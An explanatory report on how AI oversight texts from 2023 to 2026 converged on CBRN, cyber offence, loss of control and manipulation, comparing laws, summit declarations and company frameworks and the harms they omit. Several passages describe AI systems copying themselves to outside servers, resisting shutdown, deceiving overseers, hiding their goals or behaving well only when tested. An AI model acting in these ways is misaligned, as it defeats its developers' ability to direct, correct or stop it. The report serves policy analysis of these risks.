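# How AI oversight settled on a short list of catastrophic risks, and what the list leaves out

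## What a list of risk categories does in AI oversight

Oversight of advanced AI consists of the laws, official guidance and company rules by which governments and developers try to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI models. These frontier models are general-purpose, so a single one can write prose, program a computer and answer questions in chemistry. Laws often identify them by the computing power used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to belong to the top class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises this cut-off because it can miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure.

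Since 2023, the texts that govern frontier models have repeatedly drawn on a short list of four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and, in some cases, harmful manipulation. Where a legal duty or a company's safety plan depends on such a list, the categories determine which tests the developer runs before release, the level of model ability at which it must add stronger safeguards, which incidents it must report, and what kind of specialist it hires to check the work. A danger missing from the list may be just as serious, but unless another rule covers it, it has no required test or threshold and nobody is assigned to it.

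### The four domains, and three harms outside them

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, defines all four.

- CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. The Code's entry takes in accidents as well as attacks, and it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model that helped someone without laboratory training to produce a dangerous pathogen would be an example.
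- Cyber offence is the use of an AI model to carry out or greatly assist attacks on computer systems. A model might find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid and write the code to exploit it. The finding of flaws is no longer hypothetical: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
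- Loss of control is a situation in which developers or users can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Imagine a model that copies itself to an outside server and goes on running after its developer has shut down the original.
- Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale by deceptive or otherwise illegitimate means. Before an election, someone might run a million chatbot accounts that pose as neighbours and tailor long conversations to each voter. The Code's entry also reaches the targeting of a few "high-stakes decision-makers", so the number of victims need not be large.

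For each of these risks, an evaluator can test what a single model is able to do. Companies already do this for all of them except manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says that frontier developers typically base their capability tests on CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control.

Three other kinds of harm fit this approach badly. Structural risk is harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. Epistemic risk is damage to the ability of people and societies to form accurate beliefs and settle disagreements. Multi-agent risk is harm from the interaction of several AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision), and it may not appear when an evaluator tests each agent alone.

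The borders between these are not fixed. Manipulation can cause epistemic damage, but so can honest users who repeat false claims that a model made up. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts two of the three in a single category, "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", and describes the evidence there as long-term, cumulative and still emerging. Chin surveys the many broader taxonomies of catastrophic AI risk and finds their coverage "fairly subjective".

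### From a category to a public report

Under the European Commission's Code, a company that signs must identify, for each of its most capable models, both the risks its own search turns up and the four "specified systemic risks" that make up the short list. Because help with a biological weapon is on that list, the company must consider it whatever it thinks of its own model.

The company then writes harm scenarios. Chin breaks the CBRN case into a hazard (a model with the relevant abilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). A usable scenario also needs a person, such as a biology graduate who has never handled a dangerous pathogen, gets stuck at a step in the laboratory and asks the model for help.

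The next step is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become due. The Code calls this a "systemic risk tier". Tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. For the graduate, a tier might be that people with basic training can use the model to complete a laboratory task at which they mostly fail with a search engine alone (this is an illustration, not any company's wording). The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that its models have so far reached. Companies still choose their own risk tolerance, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they define the tiers in advance, so they cannot loosen that tolerance just before a release.

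Evaluators design their tests around the scenario and the threshold. One method on the Code's list is the human uplift study, in which researchers typically give the same task to people with and without the model and compare the results. Others include question sets, adversarial testing and tests that use proxies for classified material. Whatever the method, the testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attacker in the scenario could, so a scenario about a lone graduate will lead to different tests of the same model than one about a well-funded laboratory.

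The category also affects who does the testing. The evaluation team needs "relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk", which under the Code can be indicated by a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Companies must generally also engage outside evaluators with significant expertise in the same risk, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Experts in biological weapons form a recognisable profession. It is much less clear who is qualified to test for a harm that has no established field, although the Code accepts equivalent experience where a field is new.

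If the company judges the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed as planned. It can withhold or restrict the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again. Safeguards include removing hazardous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The evidence that triggers them can be quite weak, and need not prove that a model would cause an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing such weapons. The developers had this evidence only because they had tested for that risk, which the category gave them a reason to do.

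As the last step before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report includes the company's evaluation results, a justification for going ahead, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET regards this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

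California's SB 53 has a similar chain. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers' thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and public summaries all refer back to one defined term, "catastrophic risk". Part of the definition of the incidents that developers must report within 15 days also refers to it.

Listing a risk gives firms a reason to test for it, but does not guarantee that they will, or that they will test properly. CSET cites a review from before the Code took effect in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities tied to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

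### A harm with no entry

Epistemic damage can have a structural cause. Suppose that over several years most people in a country start getting their news from assistants built on two or three models. The assistants make similar mistakes, and the newspapers that would have caught those mistakes close because they have too few readers.

A harm with no category has no scenario, and without a scenario it is hard to see what the threshold would be. A country's newspapers do not fail at any particular level of model ability, and a test of one model before release would show an ordinary error rate. Without a threshold, no safeguard is required, and the company has nothing on the subject to include in its published summary. Under SB 53, a developer that never looked into the matter would have breached none of the duties that depend on catastrophic risk.

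The European Commission's Code provides a second way to identify risks, beyond the four it specifies. A company must also search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the examples it must draw on include risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. The Code also lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems as possible sources of risk. But the company decides whether such a harm qualifies, and a qualifying harm must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, which is hard to show for the slow decline of newspapers. Even if a harm qualifies, the company may replace measurable tiers with "other appropriate" criteria when tiers do not suit the risk, which it may not do for the four specified risks. The one check is that the company must describe its search to the AI Office, which could then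 ask why the search found nothing.

Other laws cover, at least partly, some of the harms that these lists leave out. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their effects on civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights, among other things. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They also argue that interactions between agents, discrimination at scale and large-scale hallucination (the confident production of false statements) can destabilise institutions but fall outside the current definitions in both laws.

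### Three ways to write a list

How much an omission matters depends on how the drafters wrote the list, particularly on what happens to a harm it does not name.

A closed definition counts only the causes it lists. Under SB 53, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a model's mistake in a safety calculation led to an explosion that killed 200 people, the incident would meet the death threshold but fall outside the definition because its cause isn't listed. Slower harms are even further from meeting the definition. *California Moves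 to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts the statute's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The closed list does give developers certainty about their obligations.

The European Commission's Code requires companies always to assess four named risks and also to look for others. Its glossary defines any list that follows the word "including" as a minimum, so other items may also belong. An unlisted harm can become part of the assessment, but only if the company's own search identifies it.

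An open description with examples can name far more harms than a closed definition, but it obliges nobody to test for any of them. Recital 110 of the AI Act works like this. (A recital guides the reading of a law but creates no duties of its own.) In the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The recital also lists the CBRN, cyber and control risks that "international approaches have so far identified", along with bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The meaning of an open description is also easier to influence. Hacker and colleagues report that several scholars criticize the flexible, open-ended list in the Digital Services Act for exposing the meaning of systemic risk to political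 pressure and to negotiation by the platforms.

### One phrase, two meanings

Two texts can share a heading and still disagree about what belongs under it. "Systemic risk" is the clearest case.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's Code reproduces, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. This definition is based on what a very capable model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systemic risks as resulting from widespread deployment of highly capable AI "across society and the economy", a definition based on how many people and institutions use the technology.

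The same harm can therefore fall into different categories. Help with a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the EU Code, but the Report classes it as malicious use. The Report's chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, and neither is among the four risks that companies must always assess in the EU. The difference is deliberate. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups behind the Code, and a footnote in the Report notes that the EU uses "systemic risk" differently.

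Both senses have an older one behind them from finance, where the phrase refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than the failure of one part. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act ties its definition to the abilities of single models, which leaves out the interactions between institutions that decades of work on banking crises examined. The financial sense still appears in AI policy. In June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, where "systemic" presumably has the financial meaning.

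Definitions of loss of control also differ, though less sharply. The EU's Code describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California's SB 53 refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Report by Bengio and colleagues requires that the system be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that resisted shutdown for an afternoon, until engineers cut the power, would fit SB 53's phrase and arguably the Code's, but not the Report's, because the engineers had a way to regain control. It would not meet SB 53's full definition unless it also caused mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

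## 2023: the first official lists, from the White House to Bletchley

All four domains of the short list appeared in official texts between July and November 2023. In that time, seven AI companies made promises to the White House, President Biden signed an executive order, the G7 group of large democracies agreed a code of conduct, and 28 countries and the European Union joined a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. These texts name many of the same risks, sometimes in the same words. But no two lists are the same, and most also include harms, such as bias, that later rules for frontier models tend to leave out.

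### Nine capabilities, and what became of them

Much of the list was already in a research paper from May. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test their models for abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so employees of companies that governments would soon want to oversee helped write the list. They objected that existing tests measured things like bias, truthfulness and toxic language, and that very few targeted extreme risks. They defined "extreme" as roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also counted severe disruption of the social and political order, such as "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse".

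The paper has nine dangerous capabilities, in a list that the authors call non-exhaustive. Six of them left some trace in the official texts:

- Cyber offence went in almost unchanged.
- Weapons acquisition covered access to existing weapons as well as help with building new ones. Governments narrowed it to CBRN weapons, or sometimes to biological ones alone.
- Self-proliferation means that a model breaks out of its local environment, earns money, buys computing power and runs other AI systems. It became "self-replication", and later a part of loss of control.
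- Persuasion and manipulation turned up mostly as disinformation, which is a narrower idea. The paper was also concerned with a model that can talk people into unethical acts.
- Deception survived as a method by which a model might escape control.
- AI development, the ability to build or improve other AI systems, got a few words in the G7 code.

The other three (political strategy, long-horizon planning and situational awareness) never got an entry. Political strategy is the planning and social understanding an actor needs to gain and use political influence. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong. A model with situational awareness can tell whether it is in training, being tested or in public use.

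These three were probably left out because they are ingredients of harm more than kinds of harm. A long plan does no harm until a person or a model uses it for an attack, and Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities. An item was probably also more likely to make the list if somebody had already built a test for it. By May 2023, evaluators had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, and had checked GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. But leaving out situational awareness matters, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested, and a good result in any of the other domains would then mean much less.

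The paper also deliberately set aside two kinds of risk. One was the risk from models that do important tasks badly, which the authors thought existing tests could mostly handle. The other was structural risk, which they excluded because such risks "depend so heavily on factors external to the model". That limit makes sense for a paper about testing models, but it is a much weaker reason for a government to leave a harm out of its rules, since governments have tools other than model tests.

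### What seven companies promised to test

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2.

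The first commitment was to red-team new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their faults, with both internal and external testers. The companies would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower "barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".
- "Cyber capabilities", such as help with finding and exploiting flaws in software.
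- The effects of "system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems.
- Whether a model can copy itself, which the text also calls self-replication.
- Harm to society, with bias and discrimination as the examples.

Two of the later domains are recognisable here, although the weapons entry leaves out nuclear weapons. Loss of control appears only as a model copying itself, which is one of several ways to lose control. Persuasion is missing. The closest item is a separate promise to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, which would not address a chatbot that persuades people through text.

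The commitments listed bias alongside biological weapons as a risk to test for. They also covered research on privacy and public reports on each model's effects on fairness. How much the commitments achieved depended on the companies, because the text gave nobody the job of checking. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they called for some third-party oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

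### From a promise to a legal duty

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, turned part of the July list into law. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main new term was the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

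- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, this time with nuclear weapons included;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what the model is doing.

The definition names every risk on the short list except manipulation. Its examples follow the words "such as by", so a model could in principle have qualified through some other danger, but CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, read the definition as highlighting three national security risks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards because, as Paul Scharre of CNAS explained, anyone who has the trained model can often remove its refusals with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training.

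This definition came with a duty to report to the federal government. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's later cut-off, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe how they protected their models from theft and hand over the results of relevant red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, the order supplied its own list of subjects, which follows the July commitments almost item by item. The order's list includes biological weapons (but not the chemical and radiological weapons on the July list), software vulnerabilities, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication, but omits bias,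 the fifth item on the July list.

Under this interim list, the duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report.

The rest of the order was far broader. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and stifled competition among the dangers of AI, and its principles cover workers' rights, civil rights and privacy. The drafters assigned these harms to other parts of government and to existing law, and insisted that using AI excuses nobody from consumer protection rules. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a national defence statute that suits weapons and cyberattacks better than biased hiring software, which may partly explain why the duty was narrower than the rest of the order.

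President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in a later order, number 14409, are similar to those in the rescinded one.

### The G7 copies the wording and lengthens the list

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* also came out in October, and it clearly draws on the commitments that companies made to the White House in July. The companies had agreed to test cyber capabilities while "bearing in mind" that these could have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system", and the code repeats this qualification word for word. Its entry on weapons is also nearly identical, with nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors added. In *We welcome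 the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection, one of the companies, describes the code as building on the July commitments. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, also finds that the code aligns closely with policies that G7 members already had.

The G7 also changed the list it copied. In its code, the G7 asks organisations to pay attention to seven risks "as appropriate". It extended self-replication to include models "training other models", added breaches of privacy and data protection law to bias, and widened tool use into an entry on health, safety and critical infrastructure. Two entries are new. One covers threats to democratic values and human rights, "including the facilitation of disinformation". The other covers an event that sets off "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" for a whole city, field of activity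 or community. This last entry is unusual because it describes how harm spreads but not what starts it. A similar chain reaction appears later in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act.

In the same month, two official lists grew out of the July commitments. The American list, which had a legal duty behind it, was shorter than the July list, while the G7's voluntary list was longer.

### Bletchley: two categories, three headings and a long preamble

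The British hosts of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, narrowed its subject in advance. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to the event, named two categories of risk. Misuse included using AI to help with biological attacks, cyberattacks or interference with critical systems. Loss of control meant risks from advanced systems whose goals people would want to match their own "values and intentions". The government wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were real risks too, but were "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country at home.

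The papers that the government published to inform the summit covered a wider range of risks. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes three: a general discussion paper, a report drawing partly on intelligence assessments, and a study of future risks. The Government Office for Science, which wrote the study, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. Even the report that used intelligence, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, warned that synthetic media could end up "eroding democratic engagement and public trust in the institutions of government".

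The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, put societal harms before misuse and loss of control. The UK government (2023) released it on 25 October and stressed that it was not policy. The societal chapter covers bias, jobs and the "degradation of the information environment". In one slow route to that degradation described in the paper, search engines that answer questions with AI may send fewer readers to news sites, which weakens the organisations that correct false stories. This could happen without an attacker and while the model works as intended.

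Its account of loss of control is also broader than most later ones. It says that AI systems might actively seek influence, but also that people might hand over more and more decisions because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. It briefly mentions political strategy again, as one example of a field in which a future AI agent might outdo human experts. A lawmaker who considered only AI systems seeking influence would worry about a model escaping from a server, and could overlook how hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI.

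The paper acknowledged that the evidence for the dangers the summit had chosen was weak. It was unclear whether frontier models helped people make biological or chemical weapons any more than a web search did, because studies had not controlled for this. Models gave cyberattackers "limited" help. No system could yet copy itself and survive online without human help, and many experts thought loss of control very unlikely. These findings describe the models of 2023, but governments were choosing their categories mainly based on how they expected the technology to develop.

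*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, combines the wide and narrow views of AI risk in consecutive paragraphs. The first affirms that human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content all need attention, and calls all of them "critically important". The second covers frontier AI, where risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and by AI that amplifies disinformation.

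China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with countries as different as Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Its loose wording makes this less surprising. "Issues of control" could refer to a model that people cannot control or to one they supervise badly, and the Declaration does not require anyone to test for either.

### Were extreme risks crowding out present harms?

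The choice of subjects for Bletchley was part of a larger dispute. The UK government's discussion paper mentions it briefly, noting that some experts argued "a focus on risk distracts from present harms". The two sides met in separate groups on the first day of the summit, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes the chairs' summaries of each group's conclusions.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Her group accepted that "current models do not present an existential risk" and that nobody knew whether AI could ever substantially evade human oversight. But it found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and it thought stronger measures might be suitable in the near term, potentially even a pause in some aspects of development. Marietje Schaake of the Stanford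 Cyber Policy Institute chaired the discussion of AI in society. That group said known frontier AI already posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

The two groups had different standards of proof. The first considered it enough that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The second pointed to systems already in use and wanted regulators to apply existing rules on matters such as privacy and liability. It also wanted developers' tests to include "societal metrics" and account for how people use a model in practice. The summary contains no request to stop testing for biological weapons.

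Supporters of the narrower focus could argue that extreme risks were the neglected ones. Shevlane and colleagues made this argument in May, when tests for bias existed but tests for catastrophe mostly did not. It also helps explain why the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, welcomed the July commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The group called such commitments "essential to establishing a safe AI ecosystem" and summarized the capabilities to be tested as "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on".

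The British government responded that Bletchley would cover the extreme risks and other bodies, including the G7's Hiroshima process, would handle the rest. This plan was reasonable, but the G7 code also covers CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and self-replication. Both forums therefore addressed extreme risks, while only the G7's voluntary code properly addressed bias and disinformation.

These texts support only a narrower version of the critics' complaint. Official documents continued to mention societal harms throughout 2023, but the one text that could compel a frontier developer to report test results omitted them from its list of subjects. Whether this left people less protected depends on how well discrimination and privacy law worked in the meantime, which the 2023 texts don't show.

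### How far the texts agreed by the end of 2023

In the table below, "named" means that the document states the risk explicitly, at least in part, and "implied" means that it states only a related or much vaguer idea. The executive order has two rows because its definition and its opening principles differ so much.

| Text | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation or disinformation | Bias and rights | Other societal harm |
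|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Named (weapons in general) | Named | Implied (self-proliferation) | Named | Absent | Absent |
| White House commitments, July | Named (no nuclear) | Named | Implied (self-replication) | Implied (watermarks) | Named | Implied ("societal risks") |
| Executive Order 14110, definition, October | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
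| Executive Order 14110, principles, October | Implied (biotechnology) | Named | Absent | Named | Named | Named (jobs, competition) |
| G7 code, October | Named | Named | Implied (self-replication) | Named | Named | Named (chain reactions) |
| UK government, summit scope, October | Named (biological only) | Named | Named | Absent (left to others) | Absent (left to others) | Absent (left to others) |
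| UK government, discussion paper, October | Named (no nuclear) | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named (jobs, news) |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Implied (biotechnology) | Named | Named | Named | Named | Implied (employment, health) |

Cyber is the only risk that appears in every row, though biological danger comes close. Only the executive order and the G7 code list all four kinds of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), so agreement on the category was weaker than the abbreviation's later popularity suggests. The texts disagree most about loss of control, although the table gives it a single column. Depending on the text, it meant a model that copies itself, a model that deceives its overseers, a model with the wrong goals, or a society that gradually hands over its decisions. Self-copying is by far the easiest of these to test for in a single model.

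Manipulation had the weakest case for being on the list. After May, it appears mostly as disinformation, grouped with democracy and rights rather than with weapons and cyberattacks. Not counting implied mentions, bias and rights appear in more of the official rows than manipulation does, so a reader in December 2023 might well have guessed that bias would be the fourth item on the list.

None of these texts set a level of ability at which a developer had to add safeguards or stop. Some companies had begun to work on such levels in their own policies, and more would promise at Seoul in 2024 to do so. The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI. A minister told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead it. He had co-written the May paper with 20 others and reviewed the British discussion paper in October.

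## 2024–2025: the Seoul commitments and company thresholds

The 2023 texts set no thresholds for a model's abilities. Those thresholds came out of a second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. There, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before they held it back. The commitments did not specify which dangers, so each company drew up its own list. The lists overlap a good deal, though their contents differ more than their headings.

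### A promise that names no danger

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai were among the companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

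The Seoul commitments make a strong promise, but they don't define a severe risk. They don't list weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or bias as risks to assess. Companies could also choose the kind of threshold, such as a level of model ability or an estimate of risk. The main limits were that thresholds should draw on advice from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate, and fit the international agreements that the companies' home governments had joined. The companies separately agreed to prioritise research on "societal risks", with no thresholds attached. On a literal reading, a company could have met the commitments with a framework that covered only biological weapons or only mass unemployment.

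At the AI Seoul Summit the next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU were more specific. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised two ways a model could pose severe risks. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, "manipulation and deception", or copying itself without permission.

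This passage omits cyber offence, the only risk that appeared in all the 2023 lists. It mentions manipulation only as a way for a model to escape its overseers, not as something a campaign might do to voters. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the countries listed in the Seoul statement.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. But the commitments the companies had made did not tie the companies to the ministers' two risks.

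The three best-known developers had published their own frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. In Seoul, these companies were mostly committing to something they already did.

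### Three companies revise their lists

METR, a research organisation that had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared the three policies that August. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the threats they share, which are help with biological weapons, cyber offence, autonomous replication (a model copying itself across servers and earning money to keep running) and automated AI research. A later edition counts twelve companies with policies of this kind. The three original companies have since changed their lists in different ways.

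Anthropic began with a broad threshold for catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the first area of work, and another for autonomous replication. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company demoted replication in October 2024 to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the level it first set did not justify them. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for help to the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

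- production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- production of novel ones;
- "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", meaning systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely;
- automated research in key domains.

None of them covers cyber offence, or nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI's trial framework tracked CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cut the list to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous replication are now "research categories", which the company studies but does not yet track, and persuasion is no longer part of the framework.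 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Google DeepMind has mostly added risks. It started with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025, it addressed deceptive alignment, the danger that a model hides its own goals from the people overseeing it (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Its definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The latest version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.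 According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its two main changes are an earlier warning level for some risks and tighter security, neither of which adds a domain.

Only biological weapons and automated AI research seem to have a clear place in all three companies' main policies today. Two of the policies include cyber offence, and one includes manipulation. Loss of control is harder to count because it goes by several names, including misalignment, sabotage, deception and replication.

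### The same heading, a different test

Two companies can list the same risk but set thresholds that describe quite different models. The table gives one threshold per domain from each company's first policy, as METR quoted them in 2024. OpenAI graded each risk from "Low" to "Critical", so the level for each of its thresholds is in brackets.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
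| Biological and similar weapons | Access "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | Helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" create a CBRN threat (High) | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" |
| Cyber offence | No separate threshold | Develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention" (High) | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" |
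| Autonomy | "50% aggregate success rate" on a set of replication tasks | Can "complete a diverse set of chained actions and acquire resources" (Medium) | Rents hardware to "run and sustain additional copies of itself" |

A model that could repeatedly break into small firms with badly maintained software, without human help, would reach Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. It might not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, which required success against well-defended targets. Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

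The autonomy row has a similar gap. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that could rent a server and do small paid jobs would be rated "Medium" and could still be released. Anthropic required stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of self-replication in the laboratory.

Some of the wording has since become more similar. Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons covers significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the second of three tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. That tier also covers people with a basic technical background, and "known biological or chemical threats". But a model meets Anthropic's threshold only if it helps people both obtain and deploy a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", while OpenAI's tier requires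 only help in creating the threat.

The companies also measure "help" against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. Meta, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), asks whether a model enables something that existing tools, including rival frontier models, do not. Under Meta's test, if a competitor releases a dangerous model, Meta's next model could offer the same help and add nothing "net new", even if it crosses a threshold fixed to 2021. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but puts a cautious company at a disadvantage if others don't use one. With a moving baseline, each company can add a small amount of risk that looks acceptable on its own, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk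 creep".

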